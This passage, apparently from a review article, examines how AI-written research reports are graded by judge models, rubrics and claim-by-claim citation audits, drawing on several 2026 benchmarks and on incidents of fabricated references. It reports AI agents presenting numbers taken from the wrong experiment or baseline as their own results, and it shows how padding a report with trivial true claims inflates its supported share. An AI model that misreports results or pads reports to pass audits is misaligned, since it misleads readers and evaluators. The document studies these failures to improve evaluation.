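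Another possible explanation for the judge models' results is that a judge model may notice a flaw but have no criterion under which to take off marks for it. The older rubric in *DREAM*, for instance, has no criterion for whether the information is current. In *ReportLogic*, where the criteria are about logic, the stronger judge models noticed damaged logic much more often than the weaker ones. Both explanations are probably partly right, and they call for different remedies. Better criteria will help if the rubric is the problem, but a judge model can't learn from a rubric, however it is worded, that a deadline has moved.

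### Natural errors with a known answer

Planted errors don't show how often real reports contain errors, because the experimenter decides how many to include. They may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. *ReportLogic*'s annotators discarded defects that were too subtle, which makes the remaining ones easier to catch. But natural errors can come with clues that planted ones lack. A research agent that found little evidence may write a vague paragraph, which a reader may rightly mistrust. That clue is missing if the experimenter plants an error and keeps the prose as fluent as the rest of the report.

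The sound versions may contain errors too, because AI systems wrote them in both *DREAM* and *ReportLogic*. If they do, the planted errors would make less of a difference.

Another approach is to let AI systems make their own mistakes on questions whose answers are known. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) contains 52 tasks, most of them built from the records of real laboratories. An AI agent receives what a laboratory knew at some point in its work and designs further experiments. A second agent returns results from the laboratory's records and from programs based on them. The first agent then writes a report, and a judge model scores it with a rubric based on what the laboratory later found.

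In one task, a test for sugar in oysters gives readings about 30% too low because a step that should transfer one microlitre of liquid delivers only about 70% of that. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, ruled them out as the cause and never tested that transfer. A reader who didn't know the answer could easily accept its explanation, because it had apparently excluded the most obvious cause.

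Wan and Zhu took 126 runs from the evaluation and had a model compare each report with the true answer, without seeing the report's score. They checked 29 borderline labels by hand and changed one.

| Label | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct | 43 |
| Plausible but wrong | 69 |
| Incomplete | 6 |
| No report | 8 |

Wan and Zhu deliberately included more failing runs than passing ones (their sampling rule works out to 89 and 37), so the 69 wrong reports don't show that agents usually get these tasks wrong. The category is called "plausible", but nobody tested whether readers believed the reports in it. It also includes reports that left a main question open even though the laboratory's records settled it.

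The sample included both correct and wrong reports for 21 tasks. On 19 of these, every correct report had a higher total score than every wrong one, with an average gap of 46% of the maximum score. For a task with three reports, random scores would produce this ordering only a third of the time. A judge who knows the answer can therefore identify wrong conclusions very well by scoring the whole report.

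This is partly true by design, because the rubric and the labels both come from the same answers, and the same model applied them. But the scores don't seem to depend much on that model. Claude Opus 5.5 and the usual judge, DeepSeek-flash, both graded 20 runs and agreed on pass or fail for 19 of them. The comparison doesn't include a judge that scored the same reports without the answers. Adding one would show how much of the clean separation comes from knowing the answer and how much from weaknesses any careful reader could see.

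At least 6 of the 43 correct reports must have come from failing runs, because the sample contained only 37 passing ones. The rubric also covers whether the agent obtained the evidence for its conclusion, so a run can fail even if its report is correct. A correct guess is of little use to a scientist without the experiment that confirms it, though someone who only needs the answer might find this standard harsh.

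Most research questions have no laboratory record to supply the answer. As a substitute, DREAM has an agent search for the key facts and put them in a checklist before anyone grades the report. Ben Avraham and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 1, how easily someone could verify the checklist items. The average was 0.91 when the agent could search and 0.73 when a model wrote the items from memory in one step. A checklist can still contain a mistake or leave out an important fact, and a judge that relies on it would then mark down a correct report.

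## Audits of reports and answers already in use

Measuring how often errors occur in practice requires checking the output of systems that people already rely on. Two audits from October 2026 do this for investment reports and for Google's answers to health questions, and a third checks research papers that AI agents wrote for a benchmark. Other failures became known only because an outsider noticed them.

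### Twenty reports on start-ups

Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, describe a system that a UK fund manager uses to sort applications from start-ups. Software gathers company-register records and the results of up to ten web searches. A language model uses these and the start-up's pitch to write a report with numbered sources. Two analysts opened the source behind every cited claim in 20 reports.

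| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 202 | 84.2% |
| Partly supported | 22 | 9.2% |
| Not supported | 10 | 4.2% |
| Source not accessible | 6 | 2.5% |

This supported share is slightly higher than the best in *DeepResearchEval* and on the text-only tasks of *MiroEval*, although those audits also covered uncited claims and searched beyond the cited pages. Even so, 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. The analysts made 29 corrections. They toned down 12 overstated or partly supported claims, removed or replaced 8 unsupported ones, repaired 3 citations and added 6 important issues the reports left out.

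They found nine such omissions. A claim audit would miss them, yet a report that leaves out a contradiction with the company's official filings could badly mislead an investor. Tang and Carson did not rate how severe the errors were, so some of the corrections may have been trivial.

The reports still saved time. Analysts took an average of 18.9 minutes to assess an application with a report and 44.7 minutes without one. They spent half of the 18.9 minutes checking sources and correcting errors. Nobody rated the reports as a whole or compared the quality of the final assessments, so the study can't show whether the analysts' decisions were better or worse with the reports. The two analysts also work with the fund manager, and one of the paper's authors settled their remaining disagreements.

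### From the share of claims to the share of reports

A small error rate per claim can leave few reports free of errors. If every claim has the same chance of being supported and the errors are independent, then:

*share of reports with every claim supported = (supported share)^(claims per report)*

The reports in *DealsFlow* contain 12 cited claims on average. If each claim independently had an 84.2% chance of being supported, about 13% of reports of that length would be wholly supported. That share falls quickly as the number of claims grows.

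| Claims per report | 84.2% supported | 95% supported | 99% supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13% | 54% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | Almost none | 0.6% | 37% |

Gemini's reports in *DeepResearchEval* average 87 claims each. For half of reports that long to have no failed claims, 99.2% of claims would have to pass.

Six of the 20 reports, or 30%, needed no correction. This is more than double the 13% the formula predicts, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The formula counts all 38 claims without full support as failures, including the six whose sources the analysts couldn't open. The analysts made only 23 corrections to claims or citations, so if each dealt with one claim, they left at least 15 of the 38 unchanged. They may have considered some of these harmless. But a report whose claims are all supported still needs correcting if it omits something important.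 If only the 10 unsupported claims counted as failures, the formula would predict that 60% of reports would have no failures.

The assumption of independent errors may also be wrong. With exactly 12 claims in each report, the 38 failures could fit into four reports and leave 16 clean, or they could affect all 20. Tang and Carson don't give the number of failures in each report. But clustering isn't needed to explain the six reports without corrections, because 29 corrections scattered at random over 20 reports would leave four or five without any.

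### Google's answers to health questions

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes at the top of search results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,481 of them in September 2026, using questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for which doctors wrote a separate rubric for each question. The overviews average 283 words, much shorter than research reports, but Agnoli and colleagues graded the same answers with both a rubric and a citation check.

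Each paragraph or bullet point counted as one statement. A small language model called HallOumi compared each statement with the pages it cited, and passed the statement if those pages supported at least half of its factual sentences. Of the 24,060 statements, 12,175 could be scored. Another 4,996 were factual but had no citation, and the rest were mostly headings, conversational text, or statements whose cited pages couldn't be read. HallOumi passed 47.1% of the scorable statements.

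This figure is too low because HallOumi is stricter than people are. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders judged 67 to be supported. HallOumi passed 76.1% of those 67 and rejected 90.9% of the other 33. A standard correction for imperfect tests uses both rates:

*corrected share = (observed share + correct rejection rate − 1) ÷ (correct pass rate + correct rejection rate − 1)*

The corrected share is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. The correction is based on only 100 statements, so the 95% range is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%. Both the uncorrected 47.1% and the corrected 56.7% leave out statements without a citation. If uncited factual statements count as failures, the supported share falls to about 33%, or 40% after the correction.

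For the rubric scores, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared each overview with the doctors' criteria.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rubric points earned, all criteria | 38.2% |
| Accuracy | 54.2% |
| Completeness | 21.6% |
| Communication quality | 64.7% |
| Overviews judged to contain no factual errors | 93.4% |
| Overviews making a specific claim that doctors had warned against | 22.2% |

Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost and false statements for 11%, so the accuracy score of 54.2% doesn't mean that nearly half of the content was wrong. The completeness score is low partly because doctors wrote the rubrics for chatbots that give somewhat longer answers.

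The last two rows show that a general question about accuracy can miss errors that a specific one finds. The two rows cover different sets of overviews, because only some rubrics included each criterion. But 28% of the overviews that passed the general check for factual errors made at least one of the inaccurate or potentially harmful claims that doctors had listed. For one question about a drug that can become toxic within days, for example, the doctors had warned against recommending blood tests every two weeks. DREAM's checklists similarly helped a judge model by giving it the current facts.

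The share of an overview's statements that had support was practically unrelated to its combined score for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01, with a 95% range of −0.02 to 0.05). Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as those with citations, which scored 39.2%.

An overview with citations has only about four scorable statements, so noise could hide a relationship here, but it is unlikely to hide a strong one. Even if reliability were only 0.3 for the supported share and 0.5 for the rubric score, a correlation at the top of the range would mean a true correlation of about 0.13.

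Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or write the answer and then look for matching citations. They couldn't test either idea. If either is right, checking the citations shows whether a reader can verify the advice but very little about whether the advice is good.

The study also includes quality scores, but these rate the cited pages, not the answers. Pages cited in the overviews scored slightly worse than Google's top five ordinary results on four of six signs of credibility, such as a qualified author and disclosure of funding. The cited pages' scores were only weakly related to scores on the doctors' rubrics, positively for one set of criteria (0.10) and negatively for the other (−0.05).

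### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

When a number in an AI-written paper has no support, the agent may have invented it or copied a real result from the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) could tell these cases apart because they had the agents' working files. The files came from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers.

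Annotators compared 256 numbers from 18 of these papers with the files. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the other 211, 158 came from the result that the paper described, 47 came from a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 were not in the files. After an adjustment for how the sample was drawn, numbers from a different experiment, metric or run made up about 81% of the unsupported numbers.

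| In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|
| Error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the baseline it was meant to beat |
| An overhead 1.57 times as large | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't call even the six missing numbers fabricated, because some came from earlier papers and the agent may have calculated others without saving them. They mention an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, which reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases it inspected, but that category doesn't distinguish invented numbers from misplaced ones.

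A misplaced number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one, especially if a paper reports the baseline's result as the new method's. It is also harder to catch, and searching the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. The program then tries slightly different values in the number's place and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them. Of the 85 numbers it certified in the labelled sample, 78 were correct. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable too, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence of an error.

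The benchmark's judge model, GPT-6 Astra, graded each paper's research integrity against a list of criteria. Across 99 papers, the rank correlation between this grade and the share of numbers that the program certified was only 0.22. Papers by Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the largest mismatches. They averaged 93% on integrity, but the program certified only 14% of their numbers. Only two or three of the judge's criteria per paper dealt with tracing numbers, so it may have checked little beyond the headline results.

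The program certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% in those of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to the agents, because in the labelled sample the program certified about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the others. That comparison is weaker than it looks because they chose about 40% of the sample from certified numbers, which brings the two figures closer together. Also, if the program certified only half of Sol's traceable numbers, it could hardly have certified 63% of all Sol's numbers. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to how easily the program can match each agent's papers to that agent's files.

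### False references in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, is one of the best-documented cases of false references that both the writers and the client missed. Consultants wrote it, using AI tools for some tasks, so it isn't a research agent's report.

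The errors came to light in August 2025, when a journalist passed on the concerns of an academic who studies welfare, according to letters that DEWR later released. The report cited two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford on six pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a principle of software design, although the article is about automation and the conditions attached to welfare payments. Deloitte acknowledged that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors.

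In September, the department wrote to Deloitte that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations", and asked for the final payment of A$97,587 back. Deloitte corrected the references and the summary of the court case, and replied that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. The department had accepted this by the time the corrected version appeared in October. Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* quotes a spokesperson as saying that "there are no changes to the recommendations".

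The recommendations could well be sound despite the false references. According to the Department of Finance, Deloitte's task included checking the computer system's code against the law and government policy, and those findings needn't depend on academic books. However, Deloitte had an obvious interest in standing by its findings, and its own chief risk officer directed the review of the errors. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department for the report's quality and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page, a further corrected version replaced October's corrected version in February 2026.

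A case like this proves that false references can get through a large firm's checks. The AI tools did a job that probably looked like formatting, so nobody checked the results as research. But we can't tell from such cases how often this happens, because reports without errors rarely make the news, and neither do reports whose errors nobody notices. The known cases also tend to involve errors that are easy to prove. An author can say at once that she never wrote a book, but someone without the files may not notice that a number came from the wrong experiment.

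A growing list of cases also can't show by itself whether errors are becoming more common. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) cites a catalogue of 1,459 legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated content. Its compiler now adds about five a day, up from two or three a month when he started a year earlier. More lawyers may be making these mistakes, but more judges and opponents are probably looking for them too.

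Bove also describes Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, which had a foreword by a Nobel Peace Prize winner and praise from well-known journalists. The *New York Times* then found more than half a dozen misattributed or invented quotes in it. Publishers choose whose praise to print, so the endorsements are poor evidence of what ordinary readers would have thought.

### Invented references in published papers

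Measuring how often references are invented requires checking papers whether or not anyone suspects them. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues reported such a check of biomedical papers in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. Topaz had started looking into the problem after a journal queried a reference that an AI tool had added to his own paper. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team's software scanned about 2.5 million papers published since January 2023 and compared 97.1 million references with the records in PubMed and other databases. It classed a reference as fabricated if no database contained a work with that title.

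The software found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of affected papers therefore rose about tenfold. Most press reports give a twelvefold rise, which is the increase in fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number grew faster because affected papers contained more fabricated references, about 1.6 each in early 2026 compared with 1.1 in 2023.

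These errors cluster within papers. If the 4,046 references had been scattered at random over the 2.5 million papers, about 4,040 papers would have been affected instead of 2,810. Most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two, but in a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. The fabricated references fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. The paper was published anyway, probably because peer reviewers don't routinely look up references.

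AI did not produce all of these references. Some appeared in 2023, before many papers written with the help of language models could have been published. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. The sharp rise from mid-2024 fits the spread of AI writing tools, but more paper mill activity or changes in which journals the database covers could also have contributed.

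The true number of fabricated references may be lower or higher than the 4,046 the team's software flagged. The team estimated that 91% of these were really fabricated, so a few hundred may be genuine. But Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate how many the software missed and left out references without a PubMed identifier. Many invented references probably have no such identifier, which would make the published rates too low. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) cites a much higher estimate by *Nature*, that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might include invalid references generated by AI, although this estimate isn't limited to biomedicine.

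Invented references are also a small part of the wider problem with citations. Topaz and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which about one in four references in medical journals contained an error. Their own audit tested only whether a cited work exists, so a reference to a real paper would pass even if the paper didn't support the claim. It also didn't assess whether the affected papers' conclusions depended on the invented references. Journals had not retracted 98.4% of those papers at the time of the audit, but few journals had found the errors, so the lack of retractions doesn't show that editors thought them harmless.

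## What a claim audit miscounts and leaves out

Claim audits can be wrong, though most of the comparisons so far treat them as the more reliable of the two grades. Auditors mislabel claims, and two careful audits of one report can produce very different percentages because they count differently. Even an audit with perfect labels misses some faults, because auditors check claims one at a time.

### Specialists who missed planted errors

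*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists label claims in AI-written research reports. The specialists were PhD-level researchers who had each published as first author in the relevant field. Each proposed six research questions, received a report on each, and picked the three reports they felt surest about. They then labelled a sample of the most important and error-prone claims.

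A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers. In most of these tests, Huang and colleagues planted an error in a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The other tests were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

They got 87 of the 143 tests right (60.8%). Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the tests contained a planted error. Their main weakness was therefore accepting bad claims. Only 23 of the tests were sound claims, so at least 33 of their 56 mistakes were planted errors they accepted. The real number is probably nearer to 56, since 33 would mean they had rejected every sound claim.

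To address this, Huang and colleagues let the labels change. Each label comes with a written reason. When an AI checker disagrees with a label, it has to submit evidence, and a specialist decides which case is stronger. If the specialist sides with the checker, the label is changed before the checker is scored.

| Round | Source of the challenges | Hidden tests labelled correctly | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
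|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The published percentages for round 1 illustrate this. The AI checker was right on 104 of the 143 tests (73%), and with its help the specialists became more accurate than they or the checker had been alone. They corrected 32 of their 56 mistakes and changed only 4 of their 87 correct answers to wrong ones. They did not improve on the 16 tests where both they and the checker had been wrong.

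Some of the gain may come just from looking at a claim again. A tendency to reject claims also raises measured accuracy when 84% of the tests contain errors, so the 90.9% figure may overstate the labels' accuracy on ordinary claims.

### One set of claims, three supported shares

Automated checkers accept some unsupported claims and reject some supported ones. Huang and colleagues ran several checkers on the 621 claims, about 61% of which were supported according to the revised labels. The three checkers in the table below all used GPT-4.1, and the last two columns are calculated from their published accuracy, precision and recall.

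| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it passed | Unsupported claims it passed | Supported share it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 78% | 91% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 23% | 63% |

SAFE looks for support in short excerpts from search results. Checkers of this kind often reject a claim when the search finds nothing, even if the evidence is somewhere in a long paper. GPT-Researcher reads more widely but tends to accept loosely related pages as evidence. Someone who saw only the totals would think the reports were mostly unsupported if SAFE did the checking and almost entirely sound if GPT-Researcher did.

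DeepFact-Eval comes closest to the labels, but it is Huang and colleagues' own checker and helped to revise them, so it had an advantage.

### Disagreement about how strict to be

Experts who accept the same evidence can still label a claim differently. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience labeled about 300 claims from AI answers about the news. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.39 for whether a claim was supported, compared with 0.83 for what type of source an answer cited and 0.72 for whether the answer was politically neutral.

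Surprisingly, experts agreed more about neutrality than about facts, probably because the neutrality guidelines were more detailed. Experts judged neutrality using a flowchart with separate rules for different kinds of question, but for claims they had a general instruction to mark something false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

Wilde and colleagues found that most disagreement about claims was over how strictly to apply this standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they justify "most".

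The standard also affects how high the scores are. Ambiguous claims counted as true, and Wilde and colleagues had tuned their AI checker to that standard, so it marked only 0.9% to 4.3% of the claims from four leading models as false. An audit that also fails unverifiable claims would produce a higher failure rate for the same answers.

Judges can agree even less on whether an argument is sound. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *DeepResearchEval*'s) used two judge models to grade 989 AI-written financial research reports. The judges agreed well on completeness, such as whether a report compares a company with named competitors (Cohen's kappa 0.71). Across ten kinds of argument flaw, the median kappa was only 0.16, and the highest was 0.29, for mistakes in calculations. When the judges looked for places where a report had dropped its sources' qualifications,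 one flagged 341 cases and the other 25, with only 8 in common.

The completeness checks specify what a report must include, while the rules for flaws leave the judge to decide what counts as "overstated". It may also matter that flaws were rarer than missing content and that one judge used less reasoning effort on them. Both judges were AI models, so their low agreement doesn't show that experts would disagree as much. But the experts in *NewsBench* had a similar problem with strictness, which suggests that an audit is least reliable on claims whose wording goes slightly too far.

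### Ten checks that all have to pass

Small differences in strictness add up when an answer has to pass several checks. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a judge model grade 160 AI-written answers and summaries, half of which human annotators had found faithful to their sources. The model first gave each one an overall verdict, then graded it with lists of yes-or-no checks. An answer passed a list only if it passed every check.

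| What the judge used | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

With ten checks, the judge caught unfaithful answers 7 percentage points more often but passed faithful ones 39 points less often. Small error rates compound across checks that each look reasonable, as they do across the claims in a long report. If each check wrongly fails 5% of faithful answers and the mistakes are independent, only about 60% of faithful answers pass all ten.

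Some checks in this study were also less reasonable than others. One allowed no inference beyond what the source directly supports, and it rejected more than half of the 40 faithful answers to questions. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

When the judge read the same ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers. The standard was the same, but a judge that weighs all the points together can overlook a borderline one. Asgari and colleagues found a similar effect in a separate test on security reports. Allowing one failed check instead of none raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, without changing any of the judge's answers.

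### When splitting a judgement helps

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares checking a statement whole with checking it in parts. The task is to find peer-review comments that misstate the paper under review. One reviewer, for example, complained that a method had been tried on only one language model, although the paper's appendix reported results for another.

In the split version, a language model that hasn't seen the paper rewrites each comment as up to six explicit statements. A cheaper model checks each statement against the paper, and the comment gets the score of its weakest statement. Song and colleagues measured the chance that a comment with a factual error scores lower than a correct one, so 50% is guessing. These are the results for reviews of papers on language processing:

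| Method | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| Cheap model, whole comment | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning, whole comment | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning, whole comment | 63.2% |
| Comment split by GPT-5.5 without reasoning, parts checked by the cheap model | 63.1% |

Splitting raised the cheap model from guessing to the level of the strongest model. But when GPT-5.5 checked the parts itself, it did no better than the cheap model. Splitting seems to help mainly when the checker can't work out what a comment implies.

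Splitting comments into separate statements also introduces errors. Annotators examined a sample of correct comments that the split version had wrongly flagged, and traced 58% of the mistakes to the splitting. The rewritten statements had added to the reviewer's point, redirected it or made it less clear. On natural-science reviews, though, the most common cause was the checking step. The split version also did worse than GPT-5.5's overall judgement when the labels included errors of judgement, such as raising an unimportant concern, which a comment can do even if every statement in it is true.

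The two methods make partly different mistakes. When they checked all the comments in a review together, the overall judgement scored 67.8%, the split version scored 69.0%, and averaging their rankings scored 71.5%. Neither method is accurate enough to use without a person checking what it flags.

### How the counting rules change the result

An auditor who labels whole sentences usually applies the same all-must-pass rule, failing a sentence if any part of it fails. Huang and colleagues count this way, partly to avoid errors in splitting sentences into claims. Suppose each sentence contains 4.4 claims, the average in ChatGPT's biographies, and each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported. Then 90% of claims are supported, but only about 63% of sentences are.

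Measuring the share of answers that contain a false claim, rather than the share of claims that are false, can change which system looks worse. In *NewsBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher share of false claims than Grok 4.3 (4.3% compared with 3.6%), but slightly fewer of its answers contained one (41.1% compared with 42.9%). Grok's answers contained more claims on average, so they had more chances to include a false one.

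An audit can also miscount citations when a sentence draws on more than one source. For example, a sentence might take the cost of a bridge from one source and its opening date from another. Neither source supports the whole sentence, so an auditor who checks each citation separately may fail both, even though the two sources together support it.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, make this criticism of the citation check in *DeepResearch Bench*. Their research agent, DualGraph, keeps a map of the facts it has found and how they relate. DualGraph scored 56% to 58% on the check, depending on the underlying model, while a version without the map scored 60% to 61%. When Shi and colleagues judged all the citations for a claim together in 20 random cases, both versions scored about 90%, so the map no longer seemed to make the citations worse.

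Twenty cases is a small sample, and the team was testing its own system. Reading citations together can also be too lenient, because two useless sources can pass alongside one good one. The rule Liu and colleagues used for search engines is a reasonable compromise, because it credits citations that fully support a claim only when combined but still fails irrelevant ones.

Auditors must also decide whether claims without a citation count. Ignoring them rewards a report that cites only its safest statements, while failing them all penalises a report for not citing common knowledge. Counting them as failures lowered the corrected supported share for Google's AI Overviews from 56.7% to 40%. Huang and colleagues note that uncited claims in research reports often combine several documents, so an audit that skips them may miss some of the report's main conclusions.

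### What produced a figure of 97.5% unsupported

The most striking result in *DeepTRACE* is that 97.5% of the statements from Perplexity's research agent were unsupported. The figure sounds as if almost everything the agent wrote was baseless, but Venkit and colleagues define the measure more narrowly:

*unsupported share = relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports ÷ relevant statements*

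A judge model decided which statements were relevant to the question. Perplexity's answers averaged 30.1 statements, of which only 22.5%, or about seven, counted as relevant. The 97.5% unsupported rate therefore covers those seven statements and leaves out the other 23. Unsupported relevant statements make up about 22% of all the statements in Perplexity's answers. The same calculation gives 34% for You.com's research agent, although its published rate is lower, at 74.6%.

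The relevance filter was meant to remove introductions and closing remarks without factual content. It is hard to believe that these made up more than three quarters of the statements in a research report. The citation figures also suggest that the filter removed factual statements. Perplexity's answers had about six citations each, and 58% were accurate, or three to four per answer. But if only 2.5% of the seven relevant statements per answer had support, there was only about one supported statement in every six answers. Most of the accurate citations must then belong to statements that the filter removed. This arithmetic is rough because it uses averages over 303 questions, but rounding can't explain such a large gap.

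Two other rules make the measure strict. The judge model compared each statement with one source at a time, so a statement that combined two sources could fail. The audit also left out sources behind paywalls or dead links, so a statement that relied on one would have looked unsupported.

The published table may also contain mistakes. For three of the seven systems, though not for Perplexity, the relevant share and the unsupported share add up to exactly 100%. There is no reason they should, because the first is a share of all statements and the second is a share of the relevant ones. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text.

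Perplexity's answers may still have been poorly supported, since its citation accuracy was 58%, well below the 79% of OpenAI's agent in the same study. But the 97.5% figure is not the share of Perplexity's claims that were false, and it isn't comparable with the shares of supported claims in other audits.

### True statements that give a false picture

Even with better labels and counting rules, an audit can miss what a passage implies but doesn't state. The invented Tolverton passage mentions the town's new tram line and then a fall in road deaths, so many readers would conclude that the tram made the roads safer. If deaths had already fallen from 12 to 8 a year by 2011, before the line actually opened in 2012, the tram couldn't have caused that fall. An audit would still pass the claim that deaths fell by a third between 2010 and 2020, because the claim is true and the passage never says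 the tram was the cause.

A language model can combine true facts about two people who share a name into one biography. An auditor can verify each fact separately, but the person described doesn't exist. Chiang and Lee (2024) studied such texts in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* and found that both citation recall and the claim-by-claim method of Min and colleagues overrate them. *MontageLie* (2025), a benchmark, contains deliberately misleading accounts made from true statements. Judge models that read the whole text had trouble with these too, so an overall rating doesn't necessarily catch the problem.

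Emphasis can mislead in the same way. A report could devote ten pages to a drug's benefits and one accurate sentence to a fatal side effect. An audit would find no errors, and would give that sentence no more weight than the date the drug went on sale.

If the report left out the side effect, the share of its claims that are supported would hardly change. An auditor needs a list of what the report should contain to notice an omission. The *RubricAtlas* team tested whether such a list works by taking a set of reports and deleting from each one the passages that answered a particular question. The average score for the targeted questions, on a 0-to-1 scale, fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge model and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other.

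However, the result depends on where the list of questions comes from. The *RubricAtlas* team built a list for each type of financial report, using 3,079 reports by professional analysts. A single analyst's report typically covered only about 54% of the questions for its type. When the team graded AI agents using only the questions from one analyst's report per task, their scores rose by 10.5 points and their ranking changed considerably. A list drawn from one expert report can therefore miss many of the same things as the report being graded.

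Asking for an overall verdict doesn't reliably reveal omissions either. Asgari and colleagues gave judge models a full inventory of a computer system, along with security reports that each missed a known problem. Without a rubric, the judges passed 75% to 100% of these reports, depending on the model. In a related test, the rubric included an open question about whether the report had mentioned every other real weakness, and the judge caught every omission that the rubric's author hadn't foreseen. But another model removed this question as too vague when revising the rubric, and the judge then caught only 8% to 25% of those omissions.

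### Claims that match a false source

A claim can be faithful to its source and still be false. In *DREAM*, for example, false claims passed a citation check. Huang and colleagues add that a source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Someone could also put a misleading document where research agents are likely to find it. The more accurately an agent reported that document, the better the agent would do on a citation check.

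Searching for other evidence helps only if the auditor finds a better source and recognises it as better. If several websites copy the same mistake, the auditor can mistake them for independent confirmations.

Checking source quality is useful but doesn't replace checking the claims. In *NewsBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 cited the most credible sources of the four models, averaging 81.5 out of 100, but 41.1% of its answers contained a false claim. ChatGPT's sources scored 74.3, but only 8.9% of its answers contained a false claim.

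### Padding a report with easy claims

A writer can also raise a report's supported share without fixing any unsupported claims. If 60 of a report's 100 claims are supported and the writer adds 40 trivial truths, such as the year a well-known company was founded, the supported share rises from 60% to about 71%.

| Version | Supported | Not supported | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 60% |
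| With 40 trivial truths added | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| With 16 unsupported claims removed | 60 | 24 | 71% |

The second version still contains all 40 bad claims and takes longer to read. The third is a real improvement, but its percentage is exactly the same. In general, adding *k* true claims to a report with *s* supported claims out of *n* gives:

*new supported share = (s + k) ÷ (n + k)*

If 40 of a report's 100 claims fail an audit, adding 300 trivial but true claims would raise the share that pass from 60% to 90%. Publishing the number of failed claims next to the percentage would expose the padding, because that number would stay at 40.

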